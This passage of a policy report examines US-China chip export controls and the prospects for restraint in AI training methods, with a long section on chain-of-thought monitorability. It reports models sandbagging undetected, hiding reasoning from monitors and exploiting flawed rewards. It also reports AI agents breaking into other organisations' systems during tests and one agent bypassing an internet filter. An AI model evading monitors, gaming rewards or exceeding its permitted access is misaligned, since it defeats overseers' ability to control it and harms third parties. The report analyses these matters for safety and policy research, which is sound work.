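Gregory Allen of CSIS and Angela Zhang are therefore both partly right. Zhang called Chinese efficiency a direct response to the restrictions, which is true of a few choices such as avoiding tensor parallelism. Allen objected that every leading AI company was already pursuing efficiency, which explains most of the other choices. The controls may also have led DeepSeek to adopt some general techniques sooner, but no one has shown how much sooner.

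### Shortages and delays in 2026

The controls could have made Chinese labs more efficient and still left them further behind. RAND points out that American labs can use DeepSeek's discoveries on their own, much larger clusters. Suppose one lab has ten times as much compute as another, and the smaller lab publishes a method that doubles the efficiency of both. The smaller lab can now train a better model, but the larger lab still has ten times as much effective compute. To catch up, the smaller lab would have to keep its best methods secret or consistently find new ones faster than the larger lab.

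The gap between the best American and Chinese models narrowed at first. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from competing models, the American lead fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, according to Abiri. He also says that gaps on two standard tests nearly disappeared during 2024. Part of that narrowing may be due to the tests themselves, since the leading model has little room to improve once it answers most questions correctly.

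The evidence from 2026 points the other way, toward a wider gap. Epoch AI estimated in May that open models were four months behind the best models overall, compared with three months in an earlier estimate. This is a rough measure of the gap between American and Chinese models, because many of the leading open models are Chinese. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, told The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, that Chinese models were 17 of the top 20 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Later estimates put Chinese models six to nine months behind.

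Chinese labs also showed signs of running short of computing power. DeepSeek and Moonshot limited what their users could do, and Z.ai reportedly delayed its GLM-5.5 model. Engineers complained that shortages were slowing their research, which is what one would expect if RAND's argument about experiments is right.

These problems have several causes. DeepSeek's limits followed a surge in use, so its shortage came partly from rising demand. American companies had also made their models harder to distil, and Beijing was blocking imports of the H200. The widening gap is therefore not a clean measure of the controls' effect. But it is evidence against the idea that scarcity makes Chinese labs efficient enough to offset the chips they lack.

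James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that building the best models takes more and more computing power, while reaching any given level of capability takes less and less. He expects China to remain a "fast follower" as long as the United States keeps its lead in computing power. A company a few months behind can offer cheap, capable models, as DeepSeek does, without ever building the best ones.

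Amodei predicted in January 2025 that the controls would greatly widen the difference in the next generation of computing clusters. Huawei's Horinger data centre is much smaller than Colossus 2, which fits his prediction. He also expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips and most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If progress depends on clusters of that size, savings like DeepSeek's mainly help the companies that can build such clusters.

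The January 2026 rule on the H200 could have provided a better test. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculate that easing the controls would reduce the speed gap between restricted and available chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. If scarcity drives efficiency research, access to faster chips should lead Chinese labs to put less effort into it. But Beijing kept most H200s out, so the test never took place. DeepSeek kept reducing computation after it apparently gained access to Blackwell chips, which suggests that it had other reasons to do so.

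### The growth of a domestic chip industry

The controls have probably had their clearest effect on companies that make chips, because a ban on foreign products creates customers for domestic ones. Liu and colleagues found that in the 2007 case, Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies, while their other patenting did not rise significantly. Cao and colleagues found a much smaller increase in patent filings among Chinese firms in the fields that supplied sanctioned technologies, and a decrease among firms that relied on those technologies. If AI chips follow this pattern, the controls should help Huawei more than DeepSeek.

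CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* attributes a major shift toward Chinese suppliers to the controls. The shift has been most visible in older, simpler chips, which cannot substitute for an H100. China's drive for self-sufficiency also began long before the controls. Caixin Global (2025) reports that domestic chips now meet half of Chinese demand, up from 13.5 percent in 2013, nine years before the October 2022 rules. An American industry association estimates Chinese government support at well over 150 billion dollars between 2014 and 2030.

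The controls gave Chinese companies another reason to cooperate. In a podcast interview reported in The Star's *Huawei’s top scientist warns of chip limit Nvidia will soon face* (2026), a leading Huawei scientist said that each side had to build its own complete manufacturing and supply capabilities to survive. He wanted chipmakers and AI developers to work together against the sanctions, and praised Liang Wenfeng. DeepSeek's software for Huawei's Ascend chips is an example of this cooperation. It is easier to attribute to the controls than anything in V3, since a lab that could buy Nvidia's best chips would have had little reason to write it.

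Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies. The companies aim to make China more than 70 percent self-sufficient across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, told The Cipher Brief that the date might be realistic for older components but was "not credible" for the most advanced chips. China still cannot make the machines that produce those chips. Sanders expects China to build a domestic AI chip industry eventually, and he considers the controls on chipmaking equipment the most important way to stop that industry from out-competing America's.

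## Why rivalry could prevent restraint in training methods

American and Chinese labs can both use an efficient training method once it works and others know about it, whatever led to it. Each then has to decide whether to use it, knowing that the other might. Restraint means that a lab or state gives up a method that would raise capability because it judges the method less safe. The best-studied examples concern the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, because people can supervise a model by reading it.

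### What restraint would consist of

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, identify the changes in training that could end this kind of supervision. Their list suggests what a cautious lab would do:

- keep the chain of thought in language that people can follow
- avoid rewarding or penalising what the model writes there, since a model that loses reward for mentioning a trick may learn to use the trick without mentioning it
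- avoid designs that move reasoning out of the text and into hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between a model's layers
- limit outcome-based reinforcement learning, which gives a model no direct reason to stay readable

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes two qualities that these measures protect. The first is legibility, or whether a reader can follow the text, which suffered when DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese. The second is coverage, or whether the text contains the reasoning that led to the answer. Hidden reasoning reduces coverage even if every sentence is clear.

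The first two measures can conflict. DeepSeek made R1 easier to read by rewarding its chain of thought for staying in one language. That reward didn't depend on what the model was planning, so it is probably less risky than a penalty for suspicious ideas, but Korbak and colleagues include rewards for style among the pressures that could make the chain of thought less faithful. A lab can also break the second rule by accident, as OpenAI did when it graded chains of thought during some of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI later concluded that this had probably done little harm. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence mostly reassuring, and its reviewer said the evidence removed 80 percent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

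Hidden reasoning is attractive because it saves computing power. An ordinary language model passes information through its layers once for each token. A looped model passes it through some of the layers again before it writes anything. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* (Understanding AI) explains that a model with 100 layers used twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while needing less memory. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power.

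A rule against hidden reasoning would need a threshold, because every model does some of its work between tokens. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a measure that could be used to set one. Opaque serial depth is roughly the longest sequence of dependent computing steps a model can carry out without passing through something people can read. An algorithm can calculate an upper limit on this depth from a model's design, so a lab could check the design before paying to train the model.

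### The case for reading a model's reasoning

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, give two reasons to expect the chain of thought to be informative. The first is that a model needs it for hard tasks. While a standard model works on one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the model can return a result to its early layers only by writing a token and reading it back. If a model has 60 layers and each step of a task takes at least one layer, a task with 600 sequential steps will force it to pass results through the text at least nine times. The second reason is that people can usually understand that text, because the model learned its language from human writing in pre-training.

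Models also tend to think aloud when they don't need to. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. Outcome-based reinforcement learning may help preserve this habit because it does not punish candid reasoning, which is one safety advantage it has over training that grades the reasoning.

Reading chains of thought has already proved useful. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the model-sharing company Hugging Face during a test. Investigators learned much of what they know about the attack from the agents' chains of thought, according to Understanding AI.

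Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. A model can write harmless text while reasoning harmfully in its hidden states. Some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and a model that knows people are reading may disguise its plans. A firm promise not to train on the chain of thought could also stop developers from training models to reason in safer ways.

### What later experiments found

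The first large tests were encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found across 24 test environments that the chain of thought almost always gave a monitor much more information than a model's actions and answers alone. Two of the company's large reinforcement-learning runs did not noticeably reduce this advantage. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a March 2026 study that tested whether models could control their reasoning text, for instance by avoiding a certain word. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 0.1 percent of the time, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers made models more than ten times worse at the task.

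The results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, were less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. OpenAI also says that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor and that it found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

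Two months later, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The March result on reinforcement learning therefore does not hold for every model. They also found that base models that predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down, and they expect monitoring to become harder as models improve. If they are right, a lab that gave up looped designs could still lose much of its ability to monitor its models as they became more capable.

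Astra uses some looping, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much that contributed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the number of steps Astra can perform between tokens is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested small open models and found that extra loops made reasoning harder to monitor on some tasks when the prompt told the model to conceal something. But looped models were not consistently harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size. Results from small models may not apply to Astra.

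Hidden reasoning can sometimes be read. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes tools that translate hidden states back into words, and one that partially recovers the intermediate steps of mathematical reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that one model with hidden reasoning keeps most of the transparency of an ordinary chain of thought, but warns that extensive outcome-based reinforcement learning might change this.

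An experiment by Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, gives the most direct reason to worry about outcome rewards. They trained three models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but only answers over the limit earned a reward. The models learned to exceed the limit, sometimes threefold, while still reasoning in their chains of thought about how to stay within it. Across all the tasks, a monitor caught only 18 percent of the answers that exploited a flawed reward, although nobody had graded the reasoning.

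This result shows that outcome rewards can teach a model behaviour that its chain of thought does not reveal. Exceeding a word limit takes no planning, though, so the result is not evidence that a model could hide a complicated plot. Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy that keeps the method. They had a language model work out from the training records what the reward favoured, and put that description in the prompt. Monitoring improved by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

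The evidence for a rule against grading a model's reasoning is stronger than the evidence for a limit on outcome-based reinforcement learning. Yan and Hewitt cite several earlier experiments showing that models trained against a monitor can learn to hide what they are doing. The effect of outcome rewards varies with the model and the quality of the reward, so a lab asked to limit them would have to give up a proven way to make its models more capable, and the gain in safety would be uncertain.

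### Restraint as a game

Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their labs. A state that goes ahead alone gains g, and the state it leaves behind loses l. Each state that goes ahead also adds an expected loss of k to both, from accidents or from models that escape control. The payoffs to one state are:

| | The other restrains | The other goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains | 0 | −l − k |
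| It goes ahead | g − k | −2k |

A state is better off going ahead if g is greater than k when the other state holds back, and if l is greater than k when the other state goes ahead. The following cases keep g at 2 and l at 6 and vary only the danger of the method.

| k | Goes ahead alone | Restrains alone | Neither restrains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −7 | −2 | Neither restrains |
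| 4 | −2 | −10 | −8 | Depends on trust |
| 7 | −5 | −13 | −14 | Both restrain |

When k is 1, each state does better by going ahead, whatever the other does. Each ends up with −2, although mutual restraint would have given each 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone would not solve it, because each state would gain by breaking its promise.

When k is 4, each state prefers to hold back if the other does, but neither wants to hold back alone. A state should hold back if it thinks the probability that the other will too is greater than (l − k) ÷ (l − g), which here is 50 percent. If k were 3, it would need to be more than 75 percent sure. Trust is hard to establish because a rule on training methods is hard to verify. Inspectors can count a data centre's chips, but they can't see which rewards its software gives.

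When k is 7, each state restrains itself even if the other does not, because the danger it would otherwise add would hurt it more than falling behind.

The numbers are invented, but the conditions show what the disagreement is about. A state compares its gain from going ahead with the harm it would add, and ignores the harm its rival is already causing. If most of the danger comes from the first state to use a method, the second adds less than k, so restraint becomes even less likely. Each government's belief about k also matters more than k's true value, and the mixed evidence on readable reasoning makes it easy for a government to believe that k is small.

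In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter saying that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone (reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). That pressure exists whenever l is greater than k, so it is consistent with both the prisoner's dilemma and the case that depends on trust. To tell them apart, we would need to know whether either state would go ahead if it knew its rival was holding back.

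*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a similar table to present the view of people who favour racing, then objects that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. A game in which both states choose once, simultaneously, leaves out this effect. In the middle case, if one state goes ahead because it expects the worst, its rival's best choice changes, and both end up with −8 instead of 0.

### A race with degrees of safety

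A state can also be partly cautious, as in a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. When e is 0, a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, and when e is 1, it considers that victory as bad as a disaster. The winner receives s and each loser receives (1 − e) × s, where s is the winner's level of safety.

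If both teams know each other's capability, it is possible to work out how cautious the leader can be:

- the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s
- the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ
- overtaking would earn it about s − Δ, and letting the leader win would earn it (1 − e) × s
- it therefore leaves the leader alone as long as s is no more than Δ ÷ e

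In this model, the leader's caution grows with its lead and shrinks with enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4. That level falls to 0.2 if enmity rises to 1, and the leader can be completely safe if enmity falls to 0.2. In the simpler game, by contrast, a state either holds back or doesn't, and its lead plays no part.

Surprisingly, close races in the model become more dangerous when the teams know how close they are. In an example with two teams, enmity is 1 and capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If they know both capabilities, the winner's average safety level is only one-third, because its average lead is one-third. Sharing test results might therefore not make the United States and China more cautious unless they had also agreed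 on limits.

*To regulate or not* (2019) models safe developers as giving up some payoff and moving more slowly, but assumes that the risk of an unsafe method falls only on the developer that uses it. Making the same assumption about risk in the two-state game would not change the conditions for restraint, because each state already weighs only the harm its own choice adds. It would halve the loss when neither state restrains, from 2k to k, so the states would have less to gain from an agreement.

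### What restraint costs in time

A lead measured in months can pay for restraint only if the delay is shorter. As an illustration, suppose that better methods raise a lab's effective compute, meaning its real compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, by a factor of r each year. A lab that gives up a method and then needs m times as much compute for the same result falls behind by:

delay in years = log m ÷ log r

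| Effective compute given up | m | Delay if r is 3 | Delay if r is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1.33 | 3 months | 5 months |
| Half | 2 | 8 months | 12 months |
| Nine-tenths | 10 | 25 months | 40 months |

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which is close to RAND's estimate, an American lead of six to nine months would make up for losing a quarter of effective compute and perhaps half. Losing nine-tenths would put American labs well over a year behind. A Chinese lab that was already six to nine months behind would be nine to twelve months behind if it gave up a quarter. The gap would not keep growing as long as the lab's methods still improved at the same rate.

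These penalties can be compared only roughly with real methods. Given the savings of 50 to 90 percent that Kahn cites for looped models, refusing to use them would mean a delay of 8 to 25 months. But the savings may be much smaller in large commercial models than in published experiments, and part of them comes from running the model, so giving up that part would not delay training. Refusing to grade chains of thought may cause almost no delay. Giving up outcome-based reinforcement learning entirely would probably cause a substantial one, given how much it improved R1-Zero's mathematics, though nobody has converted that gain into an amount of compute.

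OpenAI has directly measured what a lab gives up to make a model easier to monitor, which it calls a "monitorability tax". A smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger model that reasons briefly, and its longer chain of thought is easier to monitor. A lab that chooses the smaller model uses more computing power for each answer and loses a little capability. This kind of restraint raises running costs but doesn't delay the next model, unless the lab has to take chips away from training to run the current one.

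### How export controls affect the choice

Dario Amodei argues that export controls can give democracies a lead, part of which they can use to make AI safer. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a larger lead (Δ) likewise lets the leading team take more precautions. In the two-state game, controls could reduce the American fear of being left behind, since a rival without chips would struggle to exploit American caution.

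But a lead does not force anyone to be cautious. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine a scenario, based partly on Amodei's writing, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. To succeed, the government would have to keep its lead, stop the technology from spreading, avoid war and notice in time if its own systems were unsafe. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of war and of losing control of AI as high, and would prefer that countries develop the ability to halt development together. Their institute has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, so they set a high standard for any plan to keep building it.

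American labs also compete with each other. OpenAI adopted looping while American models were ahead of Chinese ones, so a national lead was not enough to make it avoid the design altogether. Some safety experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* describes the same fear, which it calls a race to the bottom on monitorability.

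The controls may also make the country that is behind less cautious. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Governments may behave differently from people playing a simplified game, but the result suggests that widening one side's lead can reduce the other side's restraint.

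A company short of chips gives up more when it adopts a safer method that uses more compute. If readable reasoning doubles the compute needed for each answer, a company with spare chips earns less, while one that is already limiting its users can serve only half as many. The shortage can also lengthen the delay. If a lab runs fewer experiments for lack of chips and its efficiency only doubles each year, giving up a quarter of its effective compute sets it back five months instead of three.

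Hostility could cancel the benefit of a larger lead. If controls doubled the American lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the safety level in the race model would stay at 0.4. The controls are only one cause of distrust between the two states, and nobody has measured how much they contribute. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes the dangers harder to debate publicly.

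Efficient methods spread between Chinese and American labs. If a shortage of chips led a Chinese lab to publish an efficient but opaque method, American labs could use it within weeks, and any lab that refused it would be at a greater disadvantage. Looping is already available in both countries, since the Chinese company ByteDance has published a family of looped models called Ouro. American companies also have another reason to hide their models' reasoning, which Kahn notes makes a model harder to distil. A company can hide chains of thought from competitors and still read them itself, but reasoning in hidden states is hard for even the company's own monitors to read.

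### Doubts about the race

Some critics reject the idea that a country must give up safety rules to beat its rivals. Abiri calls this idea the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it rests on three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that rules slow innovation, and that being first makes a country safer. He replies that AI capabilities spread within months, that clear rules can encourage investment, and that weaker oversight leaves a country more exposed to cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI it can't control.

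If rivals soon copy any advance, as Abiri argues, both g and l become smaller, and once both are below k, each state should restrain itself even if the other does not. Short leads also count against Amodei's argument, because a lead that disappears in months leaves little time for caution. The wider gap in 2026 weakens this part of Abiri's case, though a lead of six to nine months is still short.

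His argument that rules need not slow innovation is less useful here. It draws largely on environmental regulation, where companies often found cleaner methods that cost them little. Restraint in training methods, as this report defines it, means giving up a method that works. A lab may lose little by doing so, as with leaving chains of thought ungraded, but it can't assume that in advance.

Other scholars doubt that there is a single race. Abiri cites several, including Paul Scharre (*Debunking the AI-Arms-Race Theory*) and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (*The Most Dangerous Fiction*, 2025). One doubt is whether Beijing and Washington want the same thing. If the Chinese government cares more about using AI throughout its economy than about being first to build a superhuman system, it has less to gain from coming first rather than second. But Chinese labs may still copy every American technique for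 commercial reasons, so the government's modest aims would not be enough to produce restraint.

The result of the middle case, in which k is 4, would change if the two countries had different aims. Suppose China's gain from leading is 1 and its loss from falling behind is 3, while the American values remain 2 and 6. China would then choose restraint whatever the United States did, and an American government that understood this would choose restraint too. But if the American government wrongly expected China to go ahead, it would go ahead itself. Beijing might then decide that falling behind was more dangerous than it had thought, and go ahead as well, though it had not intended to.

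## What labs and governments have done about restraint

In 2026 AI companies stopped training runs, shelved a release and kept at least one rule about how they train. Most of these decisions restrained a company's pace for a while but not its training methods. A lab that pauses a run, for example, may later restart it with the same rewards.

### A rule about grading

OpenAI states in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that the automated graders in its reinforcement learning do not see the chain of thought. Despite an accidental lapse, this is still the clearest case of a leading lab avoiding a training method for safety reasons.

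It is a weak test of the argument from rivalry, though, because leaving the reasoning ungraded probably costs OpenAI almost nothing against its competitors.

Even with the rule, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. Giving up looped designs would have been a bigger sacrifice for the company than the rule was, and it used some looping in Astra.

### Pauses in training and release

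OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it stopped for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. This pause came closer than OpenAI's to restraint over a training method. But it was temporary, and it concerned what the models practised on,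 not whether to reward them for results.

A second round of pauses began at OpenAI on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Days later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted scope in internal tests.

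| Company | What it held back from | Kind of restraint | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Letting graders see the chain of thought | Method | Standing practice |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Pace | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Pace | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Pace, and partly method | Several weeks |
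| OpenAI | Training, testing and running its best models with tools | Pace | Until it trusts new safeguards |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | No new date reported |

Neither company waited for its competitors, or for China, to stop first. That counts against the strongest version of the rivalry argument, that nobody can slow down alone. However, each pause followed an incident or a failed test involving the company's own models. A lab whose agents break into other people's systems has commercial and legal reasons to stop them, whatever its rivals do. The pauses with known lengths were also short. Two weeks is a small part of an American lead of six to nine months, and no company gave up outcome-based reinforcement learning.

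A longer pause is harder to promise. Early company policies set conditions for halting development if safeguards were too weak for the risks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, which tests AI models. Anthropic dropped its pledge to do this in the version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

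In this policy, a company openly cites rivalry as a reason not to hold back. The policy resembles Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, in which the leader can be more cautious the further ahead it is. If two labs are level and both follow a rule like this, neither will pause. Anthropic did pause some training after an incident six months later, so the new policy didn't prevent a short pause. It removed a promise about longer ones, which would set the company back more.

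### The American government's position

July's open letter from AI company employees described pressure on both countries and companies, so an agreement among American labs alone would leave some of that pressure in place.

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the first, the one step it could carry out alone. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Global cooperation would have to include China, whose labs Amodei had earlier hoped to keep behind with export controls.

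The US government has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence", the term his administration now uses for AI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The reported terms leave the choice of training methods to the companies.

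A few days earlier, around the time of the summit covered in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), Trump had said the United States would not slow down. In November he told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he also called the technology "almost completely good" but said people had to be careful with it.

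*Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports milder remarks from Trump after the summit. He said that he and Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". A president who believes this has a strong reason to go ahead unless he thinks the danger is greater than both the gain from leading and the loss from falling behind.

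VOA quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta and had earlier made the unproven claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips. Wang warned that people might lose control of systems far more capable than they are, and called on researchers to leave the "default path".

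### What Chinese officials and labs have promised

Chinese officials also speak of keeping AI under control, but they tend to demand access to the technology as well. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Three days earlier, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning was asked about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries. She answered that AI was the common wealth of humanity, and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles around it (Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026)).

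China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, lists loss of human control among the risks of AI. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. They promised to look for severe dangers by attacking their own models and to be open about what the models can do. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment compared these commitments with Western ones in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025).

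The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has gone furthest toward a rule for stopping. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts models into three zones:

- in the green zone, developers may release the model and keep watching it
- in the yellow zone, they must strengthen its safeguards and control its release
- in the red zone, they must suspend development, release or both

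The laboratory tested recent models for dangers such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and deception. It put none of them in the red zone, so the framework has not yet required anyone to stop. Like the American policies, the framework limits what a model can do but does not restrict how it is trained.

Chinese labs have said little about giving up training methods for the sake of safety. DeepSeek kept R1's language reward to please readers, not for safety, even though it slightly reduced coding performance. ByteDance and OpenAI have both adopted looping, so labs in both countries seem willing to use a design that saves compute even if it makes reasoning less readable.

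Researchers in the two countries have had more specific discussions. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since October 2019, according to 肖, 孙 and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*. The collection's opening essay says the two governments should not neglect AI safety as an area for cooperation. At a meeting in Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 participants worked on a way to rank AI risks and on what each side means by "loss of control" (CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025)). Governments would need such shared definitions before they could agree on a limit, but the participants cannot commit either government to a limit.

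### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments first agreed to talk about advanced AI in November 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in San Francisco. Tsinghua researchers then expected more progress on the social effects of AI and its use against crime and terrorism than on defence, in advice that CSIS translated as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

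In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi revived the idea of official talks on AI, China's foreign ministry confirmed (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The first session took place in New York in September during trade negotiations. He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, led the two sides (CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). China's commerce ministry placed the session under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultation (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The same officials therefore discuss AI risks and negotiate tariffs, which gives the talks senior attention but exposes them to trade disputes.

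At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

An incident channel would help if, for example, an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test. China might mistake this for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an incident was unintended. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. He says the two governments would then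 have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and assign technical staff to run the channel.

Such a channel lowers the chance that an accident leads to a conflict, but it doesn't make the accident less likely or require either country to train its models differently.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the November meetings to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Gilad Abiri, the critic of the "Regulation Sacrifice", made a similar proposal to Chinese readers in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), arguing that the dialogue should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. Tests before release could include how readable a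 model's reasoning is, which would indirectly bring training methods into the talks. Neither government is reported to have proposed this.

The United States then tightened its chip rules in the week of the summit. It announced the limits on remote computing on Monday 16 November (CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*), and they took effect on the 19th, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The two leaders still discussed AI. On 1 December, China's commerce ministry called the rule an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, as 蕭 reported in *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*. The complaint was part of a longer protest about American trade measures, and the reported remarks contained no threat to end the AI talks.

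UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed the next official session for 27 November and were preparing the agenda and participant list. Neither government seems to have published an account of the session by early December. It may have taken place privately or been delayed, and if it was delayed, the chip rule is only one possible reason.

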